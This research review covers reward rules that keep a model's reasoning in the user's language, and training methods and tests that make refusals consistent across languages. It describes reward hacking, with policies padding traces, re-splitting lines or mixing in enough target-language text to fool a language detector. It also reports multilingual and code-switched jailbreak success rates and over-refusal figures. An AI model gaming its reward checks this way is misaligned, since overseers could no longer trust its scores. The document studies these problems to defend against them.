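| Whole response | A detector names the required language for the whole text | Write enough of the language to sway the detector, and reason in another |
| Share of words or letters | Enough of them belong to the required language or script | Add filler, or spell foreign words in the required script |
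| Step by step | Enough steps are in the required language | Pack the reasoning into a few long steps, or add short steps with little content |

DeepSeek-R1's language reward used the share of words. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the study of Greek reasoning, instead counts letters after removing code and mathematical notation:

Greek share = Greek letters / (Greek letters + Latin letters)

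The rule treats a reasoning trace as Greek if the share of Greek letters is at least 0.9. Counting letters is simple and easy to interpret, but it can't distinguish French from English. The policy could also raise the share by padding the trace. For example, a trace with 300 letters of English reasoning would reach 0.9 if the policy added 2,700 letters of Greek filler.

*Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* checks steps, treating each line as one step:

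step-level consistency = steps in the required language / steps containing any language

Steps with only mathematics don't count. A ten-step trace with six steps in Thai and four in English scores 0.6 and fails a threshold of 0.9. However, the score depends on where the lines break. If the policy merged the four English steps into one line and split the six Thai steps into nine, the trace would score 0.9 and pass with the same words.

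### The trace that passed as Thai

The mixed Thai response came from a reproduction of M-Thinker, a method from *Think Natively* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) meant to make models reason in the user's language. M-Thinker's reward runs a language detector on the reasoning and the answer, and a response earns −1 unless the detector finds only the question's language. A correct response that passes this check earns 1 plus an alignment score between 0 and 1. An AI judge sets that score by comparing the response's intermediate results with the model's own English solution.

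Zhang and colleagues report about 99% consistency in the five training languages. In *R3S*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained their own versions and report 99.7% to 99.9%. But these figures are based on the same definition of consistency as the reward, so they probably wouldn't reveal a policy that had learned to fool the detector.

The Progressive Code-Switching study trained another version and examined its answers step by step. In the Thai example, the model copied the question in Thai, then switched between Thai, English and Chinese within lines. It reached the correct answer, though few Thai readers could have followed the working. On the harder of the study's two benchmarks, only 82% of the steps in this model's answers to Thai questions counted as Thai.

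The study attributes the mixing to the alignment score. Because the judge compared each trace with an English solution, the policy could keep the English and Chinese reasoning it was good at and add enough Thai to pass the detector. With a simpler reward that checked the language of the whole response but used no judge, 97% of steps stayed in Thai.

This comparison supports the explanation but doesn't settle it. M-Thinker also penalizes a failed language check much more heavily than the simpler reward does, and in Korean it was slightly more consistent. A more direct test would compare the rewards for mixed and all-Thai solutions to the same problems.

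### Raising the required share gradually

Progressive Code-Switching (PCS) uses mixed-language reasoning as a temporary stage between English and the target language. The training works as follows:

1. Translate a random 30% of the lines in English reasoning traces, and fine-tune the model on the resulting mixtures along with ordinary English examples.
2. Train with GRPO. A correct answer earns 1, or 1.1 if its step-level consistency meets the current threshold. A wrong answer earns 0.1, and a badly formatted or repetitive response earns nothing.
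3. Start the threshold at 0.1. Every 40 training steps, raise it by 0.1 if at least 90% of the correct, well-formatted responses meet it, up to a maximum of 0.95.

The ten-step trace with six Thai steps would earn the bonus until the threshold passed 0.6. The threshold takes at least nine increases to reach 0.95, or at least 360 of the run's 600 training steps.

The researchers trained Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai. The table shows the smaller model's average results on MMATH, a set of competition-style mathematics problems. The last column counts correct answers with at least 90% of their steps in the right language.

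| Reward | Correct | Steps in the right language | Correct and consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.9% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Bonus for the whole response | 26.8% | 93.3% | 20.2% |
| M-Thinker | 35.2% | 86.4% | 23.4% |
| PCS | 33.0% | 97.5% | 32.3% |

M-Thinker got the most answers right, but a third of those answers failed the language test. The problem was worst in French, where 36.5% of its answers were correct but only 10.1% were both correct and consistent. PCS was about as accurate as the model that reasoned in English. PCS's lead narrowed with the larger model, where it scored 37.1%, compared with 34.0% for M-Thinker and 30.2% for the whole-response bonus.

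The final column favours PCS because it uses the same step-level measure that PCS was trained on. The scores also depend on the threshold, which is the share of steps that must be in the right language. In a comparison that appears to use the larger model, judging by its figures, M-Thinker scored 38.2% and PCS 37.9% at a threshold of 80%. At 95%, M-Thinker fell to 22.9% and PCS to 34.3%. M-Thinker's disadvantage therefore comes mostly from traces that were largely, but not entirely, in the right language.

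The methods also began with different fine-tuning data, so the reward may not explain the whole difference. A narrower experiment gives better evidence that the gradual schedule helped. It replaced the rising threshold with a bonus proportional to step-level consistency from the start of training. The policy changed language faster, but its accuracy stayed below that of PCS throughout.

To see whether the policy had learned to hide English in long lines under PCS, the researchers examined the longest line of each response. In French, these lines averaged 223 tokens, compared with 184 under the whole-response bonus. In Thai, they were about the same length under both. The detector assigned at least 96.7% of them to the right language, and an AI judge found mixing in no more than 1.6%. Hidden English is therefore unlikely, but this check would miss short lines of filler, which the repetition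 rule would catch only if the policy kept repeating them.

### Attacking a reward before training

In the Greek study, researchers looked for exploits in the reward before using it for training. They had already fine-tuned several models to reason in Greek and planned further reinforcement learning on one from the Qwen family. They wrote 28 attacks on the planned reward, including traces with no reasoning, English hidden in code blocks, long lists of numbers, and fluent Greek filler containing no computation.

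The process exposed three exploits in the draft reward, including the Greek filler, which had received a full score. In response, the researchers required each trace to contain an intermediate value other than the final answer. Fluent Greek alone would no longer pass, but a policy might still pass by inserting an irrelevant number.

A pilot run revealed that the reward for following language instructions never received the instructions, so it scored zero every time without producing an error. None of the 28 attacks could have exposed this fault, because it was in the data sent to the reward.

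The researchers then trained four versions of the model on the same 2,000 prompts. One received random rewards as a control. The last column of the table covers Greek questions with an instruction to reason in English.

| Reward | Reasoned in Greek | Omitted the required answer line | Reasoned in English when told to |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 98.0% | 24.1% | 44.8% |
| Random | 98.1% | 22.1% | 44.1% |
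| Correctness, format and finishing | 98.2% | 2.5% | 48.8% |
| + language of the question | 98.0% | 5.6% | 45.9% |
| + language instructions | 98.3% | 2.8% | 53.9% |

The random reward barely changed anything, so the large improvement in format came from the real rewards. The rate of Greek reasoning was still 98.2% when the reward did not depend on language, so the language reward had almost no room to raise it.

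This result doesn't contradict the drift towards English in other experiments, because the policy had little opportunity or incentive to switch. It already reasoned in Greek on 98% of questions. In an earlier comparison using the same questions, changing only the language of the reasoning made no significant difference to accuracy. The result also comes from a short run with one model and one random seed per reward.

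The 98.2% figure measures the script, not the quality of the reasoning. People read only about 150 traces per condition, in a separate check for language switches, and nobody assessed whether a Greek speaker could follow the arguments.

### Bonuses, gates and penalties

The effect of a language rule depends on how the developer combines it with the reward for a correct answer. An additive reward includes a separate bonus for language. An all-or-nothing gate withholds the reward for correctness unless the response passes the language check. The table compares five rules, assuming that every response meets the other requirements.

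| Rule | Correct, passes language check | Correct, fails it | Wrong, passes it | Wrong, fails it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive bonus | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| PCS | 1.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| LANG (gate) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M-Thinker (gate) | 1 to 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Nemotron-Cascade (penalty) | Reward model's score | Lowest score in batch − 10 | Reward model's score | Lowest score in batch − 10 |

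With the additive bonus, a policy that solves a share e of problems in English and a share t in the target language earns 0.9e on average by reasoning in English and 0.9t + 0.1 by reasoning in the target language. The target language pays better only if

e − t < 0.1 / 0.9 ≈ 0.11

A bonus of 0.1 can therefore make up for a loss of about 11 percentage points in accuracy, but no more.

Zhang and colleagues' results roughly fit this calculation. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 50.0% of problems when the reward ignored language and 31.7% with the gate but no alignment score. The bonus is too small to make up for this 18-point gap, and with it the model never kept to the question's language in any of the five training languages. The gate alone raised language consistency to 99.2%.

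With the bonus, a 7-billion-parameter model gave consistent responses at least 90% of the time in four languages but never in Korean. Korean also had the largest accuracy gap, at 13 points. However, the model had written consistent Korean responses less than 1% of the time after fine-tuning, so training may have had too few to reinforce.

The gate succeeded, but it lowered accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' ablation of M-Thinker, removing the language rule from the smaller model's full reward raised its accuracy from 35.6% to 50.2%, although the model then answered in English. This contradicts the Greek study, which describes M-Thinker's language reward as causing no loss of accuracy.

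A gate isn't always better than a bonus. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, 55.5% of Qwen3 4B's answers were both correct and consistent under the bonus, compared with 55.9% under M-Thinker, which uses a gate. On English questions, however, the share fell from 51.4% in the original model to 39.7% under the bonus and 25.2% under M-Thinker. This combined score doesn't show whether the models became less accurate or began answering English questions in other languages, as one policy did after training with a bonus for Indian scripts.

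Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language-Adaptive Hint Guidance* that gates can also leave a policy with nothing to learn from. If a policy produces a correct, consistent answer 2% of the time, about 85% of groups of eight answers will contain no such answer, and under LANG's rule every answer in those groups earns zero.

To avoid this, LANG adds the beginning of a worked solution in the target language to the prompt, then gradually withdraws these hints. On MMATH, Qwen2.5 7B gave correct, consistent answers to 28.6% of problems with LANG and 26.3% with a language reward but no hints. In a pilot that kept the hints throughout training, the policy earned higher rewards but did worse once the hints were gone, and its answers became repetitive.

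NVIDIA uses a harsher penalty in RLHF for its Nemotron-Cascade models (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *Nemotron-Cascade*). If a prompt is entirely in English and the reasoning or answer contains any non-English token, the response receives the lowest score in the batch minus 10, which guarantees that it ranks last.

Such a large penalty can also weaken the training signal from the other answers. Suppose seven English answers score 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and a mixed one scores 3. Under GRPO, the advantages of the best and worst English answers differ by 3.2. If the lowest score in the batch is −2, the penalty moves the mixed answer to −12, and that difference shrinks to 1.1. Training still favours the better English answers, but less strongly.

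### What the rules cost people who mix languages

M-Thinker, LANG and PCS trained on single-language questions, so their results don't measure the effect on bilingual users, but their reward rules show what training would encourage. A user might write in a mixture of Hindi and English and get a correct reply in the same mixture. If that reply fails M-Thinker's language check, it earns −1, while a wrong reply in one language earns 0. LANG gives both replies 0. PCS still favors the correct reply, giving it 1 and the wrong one 0.1.

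GRPO can turn the loss of even a seemingly harmless additive bonus into a heavy penalty when every answer in a group is correct and only one mixes languages.

Every check also needs a required language, and a mixed prompt may not have one. Zhou, Resck and colleagues tested a detector that often labels mixed Hindi-English prompts as English. If a developer used a detector like that to set the required language, training would push the policy to answer many of those users only in English. A check that counts letters in Hindi's usual script would also give a score of zero to Hindi typed in Latin letters, even if it contained no English.

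Nemotron-Cascade's penalty applies only when the prompt is entirely in English, so it doesn't affect mixed prompts. But people often ask in English for help with another language. As Wang and colleagues describe the rule, it has no exception for these requests, so a correct answer to "How do I say 'thank you' in Japanese?" would be penalized.

The Greek study acknowledges a similar drawback in technical writing, where Greek speakers routinely borrow English terms. It treats all switching as a defect and doesn't measure whether avoiding English made the terminology less accurate.

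When a prompt explicitly asks for reasoning in a particular language, such as English, the model is rewarded for using that language instead of the language of the question. This raised compliance with such instructions from 44.8% to 53.9% without reducing Greek reasoning on ordinary Greek questions. The model still failed to follow the instructions almost half the time.

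## Which training methods make refusals more consistent across languages?

Several training methods can make refusals much more consistent across languages, at least in the open models tested, most of which have fewer than 10 billion parameters. Some methods add safety data in more languages, while others use a model's own behaviour in English to guide its behaviour in other languages. In one experiment, training in four languages cut a Llama model's average attack success rate across ten languages from 21% to 2%.

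There is much less evidence about code-switching, and MPO is the only one of the main methods with published results on mixed-language requests. It reduced the success rate of mixed-language attacks on Llama from 18.1% to 1.6%, although the training included no mixed-language text. But the results don't show whether the model also began to refuse harmless mixed-language requests.

A developer can change the training data, the training objective or the weights, or put a filter in front of the model. *How I Aligned Your Model* adds data made from translated templates. *MPO* changes the objective so that preferences in other languages match those in English. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to behave as it does when it can also see the request in English. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (Liang, Wang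 and Wang, 2026) calculates a small change to the weights. The table shows average attack success rates for one Llama model from each study.

| Method | Model | Languages used | Results for other languages | Before | After | Results for mixed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template data | Llama 3.1 (8B) | 44 | Yes | 15.9% | 2.0% | No |
| MPO | Llama 3.1 (8B) | 7 | Only within mixed text | 31.9% | 6.0% | Yes |
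| Self-distillation | Llama 3 (8B) | 4 | Yes, 6 | 21.2% | 2.0% | No |
| Weight editing | Llama 3.2 (3B) | 8 | No | 13.5% | 8.2% | No |

The rows aren't directly comparable because the studies used different prompts and judges. The MPO and self-distillation studies also counted muddled replies as successful attacks, so part of the improvement they report could come from clearer replies.

### Data from translated templates

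A model with strong safety training may refuse to translate harmful prompts, which makes multilingual safety data hard to produce. *How I Aligned Your Model* avoids this by taking out the harmful words first:

1. A language model replaces the words that make an English prompt harmful with labelled blanks. The result might be "Write a speech praising [group]".
2. The model translates this template, which is now harmless.
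3. It fills the blanks in the target language. An extremist movement would make the example harmful, and a choir would make it harmless.
4. A second model checks that each prompt reads naturally and is as harmful or harmless as intended.

The researchers also made localized versions, which name a real group, event or institution from the relevant culture. Their dataset, MSafeTemp, expands 2,500 English prompts into about 1.8 million in 44 languages. A separate test set expands 200 prompts from the HarmBench benchmark into about 216,000 in 60 languages.

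The table shows attack success rates for eight open models on the HarmBench set, with over-refusal on the harmless versions in the last column.

| Model | Original English | Translated | Localized | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (27B) | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 31.8% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 6.5% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Olmo 3.1 (32B) | 0.0% | 13.7% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
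| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 13.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| Apertus (8B) | 8.5% | 10.1% | 12.2% | 10.2% |
| Apertus (70B) | 8.5% | 13.0% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| Apertus v1.5 (8B) | 0.0% | 1.9% | 1.8% | 25.1% |

Olmo complied with none of the original English prompts but with 13.7% of the translated ones, so testing only in English would not have revealed this weakness. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b complied with only 0.4% of the translated prompts, but it also refused 31.8% of the harmless prompts.

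Translation sometimes made models safer. Llama 3.3 complied more than twice as often with the original English prompts as with the translations. Gemma 4 was also safer after translation on this set, but on a second set of 500 prompts, translation raised its attack success rate from 0.8% to 3.2%. Whether translation makes a model more or less safe can therefore depend on the prompts as well as the model.

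The translated prompts differ in language and also have new words in the blanks. Testing only one set of words per template would miss about half of the templates that can get a model to comply, so some of Olmo's increase may come from the new words rather than the change of language.

The same problem affects the localized prompts. When the rest of the wording was unchanged, local and generic fillings led to compliance about equally often, but fewer than half of the harmful behaviours that succeeded with one also succeeded with the other. Localized data can evidently expose failures that translation misses. But any new filling can change the result, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from culture.

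The reported over-refusal rates are probably overestimates. In a small human study, raters agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones. They often rejected a harmless label because the softened prompt still seemed harmful, so some of the gpt-oss-20b refusals counted as over-refusals may have been reasonable.

The researchers then used MSafeTemp to train four chat models. They fine-tuned the models on a mixture of refusals, answers to harmless prompts and general instructions before applying Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) to pairs of answers sampled from each fine-tuned model. The table shows the results on the HarmBench set and scores on the GSM8K mathematics problems.

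| Model | Attack success: before | Fine-tuned | + DPO | Over-refusal: before | Fine-tuned | + DPO | Mathematics: before | + DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus (8B) | 10.3% | 3.0% | 1.4% | 10.3% | 13.4% | 6.3% | 63.3% | 51.4% |
| Apertus v1.5 (8B) | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 23.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% | 80.2% | 72.4% |
| Olmo 3 (7B) | 21.5% | 4.3% | 2.9% | 2.7% | 28.4% | 19.8% | 83.0% | 76.2% |
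| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 15.9% | 1.7% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 14.1% | 5.3% | 84.0% | 68.5% |

Fine-tuning made Olmo and Llama refuse many more harmless prompts. DPO reversed most of this increase in Llama but much less of it in Olmo. All four models also lost 7 to 16 points in mathematics. The researchers suggest this may be due to the quality of the general instructions they mixed in.

Results improved almost as much in languages outside the training set as in those in it, but the test prompts came from the same template process as the training data. On a separate multilingual toxicity test, two of the four models improved and two got worse. Llama's over-refusal rate on OR-Bench rose from 4.6% to 24.8%, although the study's AI judge classified about 20% of the benchmark's supposedly harmless prompts as harmful.

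### Matching the English reward gap

*MPO* needs far fewer examples, because it uses the model's own English preferences as a target. For each harmful request, it takes a safe answer and an unsafe one and measures how much more probable the model finds the safe answer. This is the reward gap:

gap = ln P(safe answer | request) / n_safe − ln P(unsafe answer | request) / n_unsafe

Here n is the number of tokens in each answer. Dividing by n matters because unsafe answers tend to be longer than refusals, and each extra token makes an answer less probable.

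Llama 3.1 had an average gap of 1.58 in English, where it complied with 9% of requests, and 0.05 in Swahili, where it complied with 57%. The gap is only a rough guide to compliance, though. Qwen2.5 had a slightly larger gap in Swahili than in Bengali, but its attack success rate was 98% in Swahili and 69% in Bengali.

Training minimizes

loss = (β × gap in the other language − gap in English)² + (change in English activations)²

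The English gap comes from a frozen copy of the original model, and β is a scaling constant. The second term discourages changes to how the model processes English. The table gives an invented example of the first term with β = 1.

| | Safe answer, average ln P per token | Unsafe answer, average ln P per token | Gap | First term of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, frozen | −0.8 | −2.4 | 1.6 | |
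| Swahili, before training | −2.0 | −2.1 | 0.1 | 2.25 |
| Swahili, after training | −1.5 | −2.7 | 1.2 | 0.16 |

Training can reduce the loss by making the safe Swahili answer more probable, the unsafe one less probable, or both. Once the gap between the two answers matches the gap in English, this term no longer changes the model, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

The researchers used 100 preference pairs in each of seven languages. On the MultiJail prompts, Llama's average attack success rate fell from 31.9% to 6.0% with MPO, and to 14.7% with DPO on the same data. General-knowledge scores barely changed. MPO needed a good target, since attack success rose to 58.2% when the researchers used the Bengali gap as the target instead of the English one.

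They also tested the models on the 315 mixed-language prompts from Yoo and colleagues. Successful attacks on Llama fell from 57 to 5. On Gemma 2, they fell from 15 to 6 with MPO but rose to 18 with DPO. The mixtures included Italian, Javanese, Thai and Vietnamese, none of which were in the training data. These results are the best evidence that training on separate languages can improve refusals of mixed text.

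But the main results don't include over-refusal, so a model that refused every mixed-language message would get a perfect score on this test. The attack success rate against Llama also fell in English, from 14.6% to 2.2%, so the model may have become more cautious in general.

### Learning from the same model in English

Qin and colleagues train without example answers by using one model in two roles. The student receives a harmful request in, say, Bengali. The teacher, a frozen copy of the same model, receives the Bengali request, its English version and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. Training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's.

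The method gives more weight to some tokens than others:

weight = teacher's certainty × (1 − student's probability for the teacher's preferred token)

Suppose the teacher is about to begin a refusal with a certainty of 0.9. If the student gives the same token a probability of 0.2, the weight is 0.72. If the student already gives it 0.95, the weight is 0.045. These weights focus training on places where the student is about to depart from a refusal. They make a fairly small difference, lowering Llama's attack success rate from 3.3% to 2.0%.

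The training prompts were in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. Attack success against Llama also fell in languages outside that group, from 69.5% to 4.1% in Swahili and from 39.4% to 5.1% in Javanese. Llama's general-knowledge score stayed at 48.2%.

Qin and colleagues compared this with other methods on the same model. MPO reduced average attack success from 21.2% to 11.8%. DPO reduced it further, to 8.4%, although MPO had outperformed DPO in its own study. But DPO also lowered the general-knowledge score to 41.5%, while MPO left it almost unchanged. A defence based on the model's refusal direction had no benefit.

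Qwen3 8B's attack success rate in Swahili fell from 94.9% to 63.8% when it trained on answers written by the teacher. That 63.8% consisted of 57.1% invalid answers and only 6.7% unsafe ones. The model had learned to reason safely in English but still couldn't write a proper refusal in Swahili.

Generating answers for the training data cost nothing, compared with an estimated $1,200 for the preference pairs that MPO or DPO would need. The method still requires good translations of the prompts, and it can only pass on safe behaviour that the model already has in English. Giving the teacher a ready-made refusal instead of the English request and reasoning instruction cut Llama's general-knowledge score from 48.2% to 18.6%. Over-refusal is a risk because all the training prompts raised safety issues, but the main tests measured only attack success and general ability.

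### Editing the weights

Liang and colleagues calculate a change to the weights directly, without gradual training. They first find "safety neurons", which respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts. They then look for a change ΔW to the weights feeding these neurons that minimizes

‖X_harmful ΔW − D‖² + γ‖X_harmless ΔW‖² + λ‖ΔW‖²

X_harmful contains the neurons' inputs for harmful prompts in a lower-resource language, and X_harmless contains their inputs for harmless prompts. D is the difference between the neurons' responses to harmful prompts in English and in the lower-resource language. The first term reduces that difference, the second preserves responses to harmless prompts, and the third keeps the change small. The constants γ and λ set the balance among the three terms.

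For example, suppose a neuron's two inputs are (1, 1) for a harmful Bengali prompt and (1, 0) for a harmless one. With weights of (0.2, 0.3), its outputs are 0.5 and 0.2. If harmful English prompts produce 2, the output for the harmful Bengali prompt is 1.5 too low. Adding 1.5 to the second weight raises that output to 2 and leaves the harmless one at 0.2, whereas adding it to the first weight would raise both. If the two prompts had identical inputs, no change to the weights could raise one output without raising the other.

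On 313 harmful Bengali prompts, the edit cut Qwen2.5 7B's unsafe answers from 98 to 60, MPO alone cut them to 25, and the two together cut them to 11. For Llama 3.2 3B in Bengali, the edit cut unsafe answers from 110 to 65, while MPO cut them only to 91. But the edit also raised Llama's unsafe answers in Hebrew from 39 to 46, so a better average across languages can hide a worse result in one of them.

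When Liang and colleagues left out the harmless examples meant to preserve general ability, a 1-billion-parameter Llama's mathematics score fell from 18.4% to 11.0%.

### How far does training in one language carry?

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* tested whether refusal training transfers across languages. It started with an "abliterated" version of Llama 3.1 8B, whose refusal direction had been removed, and used DPO to restore refusals in separate copies trained on different European languages. The table shows attack success rates for some of these copies.

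| Training language | Spanish | Portuguese | Czech | Slovak | Lithuanian | Latvian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.4% | 0.4% | 2.4% | 3.6% | 3.4% | 6.2% |
| Spanish | 0.8% | 1.9% | 7.6% | 8.4% | 18.0% | 23.8% |
| Portuguese | 2.1% | 4.9% | 7.8% | 23.7% | 20.9% | 26.1% |
| Czech | 5.1% | 5.4% | 1.2% | 6.1% | 16.1% | 18.8% |
| Slovak | 10.1% | 9.4% | 4.6% | 5.0% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
| Lithuanian | 18.6% | 14.9% | 15.1% | 12.3% | 5.0% | 13.8% |
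| Latvian | 26.1% | 22.1% | 23.9% | 18.4% | 18.0% | 8.1% |

Refusals transferred better between related languages. Training on Portuguese, for example, helped much more in Spanish than in Slovak or Latvian. But training on English helped more than training on the related language in all six columns. The original Llama may have learned to refuse mainly in English, in which case training on English would only have restored that behaviour.

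Training on English alone carried over less well in the 70-billion-parameter model, which then complied with 19.8% of harmful requests in Slovenian, compared with 1.5% after training on all 12 languages. The English set had only a twelfth as many pairs, so the number of languages may not explain the whole difference. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the average attack success rate was slightly lower after training on English alone (2.5%) than after training on all 12 languages (3.5%).

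The smaller model got good results after English training, but it also answered in the user's language much less often, with drops of nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. According to the paper, forcing a small model to answer in the language of the prompt can make it less safe.

The single-language runs partly support this. Training on a language often made the model use it more, but in 7 of the 11 non-English languages, it also produced a higher attack success rate than training on English. The evidence is indirect because these runs changed the training data as well as the language of the answers. The larger model didn't show the same trade-off. It answered almost entirely in the user's language, and its attack success rate averaged 0.5% after training on all 12 languages.

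The study also found that gpt-oss-20b almost always refused in English, whatever the language of the request. This is safe, but a user who reads only Latvian wouldn't know why the model hadn't helped.

### Translate first, or train the filter on real forms?

A filter is a separate classifier that checks a message before the chatbot answers it. It can translate every message into English and classify the translation. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) found that in 13 of 16 languages, this approach beat classifiers that lacked matching training data. The benefit was larger for languages with more resources and better machine translation, so it may be smallest in the languages where models refuse least reliably. Translation can also soften or lose a message's harmful meaning.

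The alternative is to train a filter on the forms people write in. Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *BanglaShield*, put 10,245 Bangla prompts into three forms: Bangla script, Latin letters, and Bangla mixed with English, Hindi or Urdu. They trained a small classifier with 237 million parameters to label each prompt safe, offensive, harmful or severe. The table shows the classifier's F1 score averaged over the four labels. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

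| Tested on | Trained on Bangla script | Trained on mixed text | Trained on romanized text | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangla script | 87.2 | 81.2 | 44.7 | 87.8 |
| Mixed text | 76.3 | 85.9 | 34.6 | 88.3 |
| Romanized text | 39.4 | 42.9 | 80.2 | 84.4 |

Training on Bangla script carried over fairly well to mixed text but not to romanized text. Existing filters were also weakest on romanized text. PolyGuard missed 33% of the unsafe prompts in Bangla script, 35% in mixed text and 60% in romanized text. IndicGuard missed 30%, 32% and 63%, even though *IndicGuard* (2026) reports F1 scores of 0.84 to 0.87 for prompts in English and five Indian languages. The BanglaShield classifier missed no more than 1% in any form.

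That comparison favors BanglaShield because it was trained on prompts from the same sources as the test. Of the 698 safe test prompts, 576 were customer complaints that the researchers created from product reviews using templates. These are easy to distinguish from harmful requests, so the test provides little evidence of how often models wrongly refuse ordinary questions on sensitive subjects.

The mixed prompts were also artificial. Software replaced some words with translations and left the rest in Bangla script, so the test didn't cover text that is both mixed and romanized, which is common in casual messages.

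Filters can reduce harmful answers, but they also block prompts that chatbots should answer. Across six chatbots, IndicGuard would have cut compliance with harmful and severe requests in Bangla script from 36% to 17%, and PolyGuard would have cut it to 20%. But these filters blocked up to 63% of the merely offensive prompts that the chatbots should have answered. Asking each chatbot to classify the prompts itself cut harmful compliance only to 30%.

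An older test suggests that code-switching isn't always harder for filters than translation. Yang, Roth and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity*, ran four filters on MultiJail and on Yoo and colleagues' code-switched versions of its prompts. All four did best in English. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of 76.7 on translated prompts and 75.3 on code-switched ones, while MD-Judge scored higher on the code-switched prompts (49.6) than on the translated ones (37.1). Every prompt was harmful, though, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored 100.

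No direct comparison of the two approaches on romanized and mixed requests seems to exist.

### Training on code-switched text

The closest work on training a chatbot with mixed text involves Singlish, a variety of English in Singapore that draws on other local languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* describes a 2025 study that combined supervised fine-tuning with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only individual answers labelled good or bad, not pairs of answers to compare. The combination reduced toxic output by 99%. But avoiding toxic language in Singlish is a different task from refusing a dangerous request.

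Other researchers have trained filters. According to the same review, LionGuard 2, which was trained partly on mixed Singlish text, outperformed commercial moderation services across 17 benchmarks. *MrGuard* (2025) used supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO to train a filter to explain its reasoning. That filter remained robust to code-switching, according to the review.

A non-exhaustive search found no experiment comparing a chatbot trained to refuse harmful code-switched requests with one trained to refuse the same requests in separate languages. Ceccatelli and colleagues list safety training on code-switched speech as something still to explore. The available results suggest that whether a model needs such data may depend on the form of the text. MPO improved refusals of mixed text without training on any mixed examples, whereas BanglaShield needed romanized examples to classify romanized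 text well.

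## How should consistency across languages be tested?

A consistency test should give a model the same harmful and harmless requests in every form people are likely to use, have fluent speakers check the answers, and report a result for each language. An average alone can mislead, because two models could each comply with 5% of harmful requests on average while one complies with 6% in its weakest language and the other with 18%.

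The test also has to be large. Distinguishing a 1% attack success rate from a 3% rate takes about 765 prompts per language, and MultiJail has only 315. AI judges make it practical to score that many answers, but researchers don't always check the judges' accuracy in the languages where errors are most likely.

### Writing the requests

Each request should appear in English, in translation, in the same translation written in Latin letters if people write the language that way, and in the mix of the two languages that bilingual people use. If the intent is the same in all four, comparing English with the translation measures the effect of language, and comparing the translation with the Latin-letter and mixed versions measures the effects of script and mixing. To check that the intent is unchanged, a second translator can translate each prompt back into English without seeing the original.

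Translation software isn't reliable enough by itself to prepare test prompts. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describe a joint test by government AI safety institutes where machine translation into Cantonese often drifted into Mandarin, so a native speaker had to edit it heavily. They also warn that leaving English names in a translated prompt can turn it into a mixed-language one. Bilingual speakers should write the prompts that are meant to be mixed, since software that swaps in foreign words can produce sentences nobody would write.

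Translation also misses harms that have no English equivalent. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), guidance from an industry body on testing for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, therefore recommends prompts that native speakers write from scratch. These prompts have no English counterpart, so they belong in a separate set. MSafeTemp's localized prompts are a compromise because they change names and institutions but keep a shared template.

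Every harmful request also needs a harmless counterpart with similar wording, in the same four forms. Otherwise, a model that refused everything in Punjabi would get a perfect score.

### Separating confusion from refusal

Reviewers should sort replies to harmful requests into at least four groups: harmful help, refusals, relevant but harmless answers, and unclear replies. GPT-4's 2023 results in Hmong show why. Attacks succeeded 28.9% of the time, but most of the replies were unclear, and 86% of the clear ones were harmful. The 28.9% rate describes the risk from that version of the model, while the 86% rate suggests that refusals could be very weak if a later version understood Hmong better and had no extra safety training.

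Testers can check comprehension by asking the model, in a separate conversation, to do the harmless counterpart of the task or to explain what the request means. If it can't, its failure to help with the harmful version is poor evidence of safety.

The Frontier Model Forum also recommends testing the model separately from the finished product, which may include filters. If the product answers a harmful request in Swahili, the developer needs to know whether the model failed to refuse, the filter failed to block it, or both. Otherwise, a strong filter could hide the model's weakness until someone used the model without the filter.

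### Three measures of consistency

Once reviewers have decided which answers are harmful, three measures summarize how much language matters:

- The worst-language rate is the highest attack success rate in any language tested.
- The gap from English is a language's attack success rate minus the English rate.
- The verdict-change share is the proportion of requests that get a harmful answer in some of the languages but not in others.

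The table gives invented results for two models.

| | English | Spanish | Hindi | Bengali | Zulu | Average | Worst-language rate | Largest gap from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4% | 4% | 5% | 6% | 6% | 5% | 6% | 2 points |
| Model B | 1% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 18% | 5% | 18% | 17 points |

Model B would look safer in an English-only test, but it gives harmful answers in Zulu three times as often as Model A. Measuring only the gap between English and other languages isn't enough either, because a model that complied with 30% of harmful requests in every language would have no gap.

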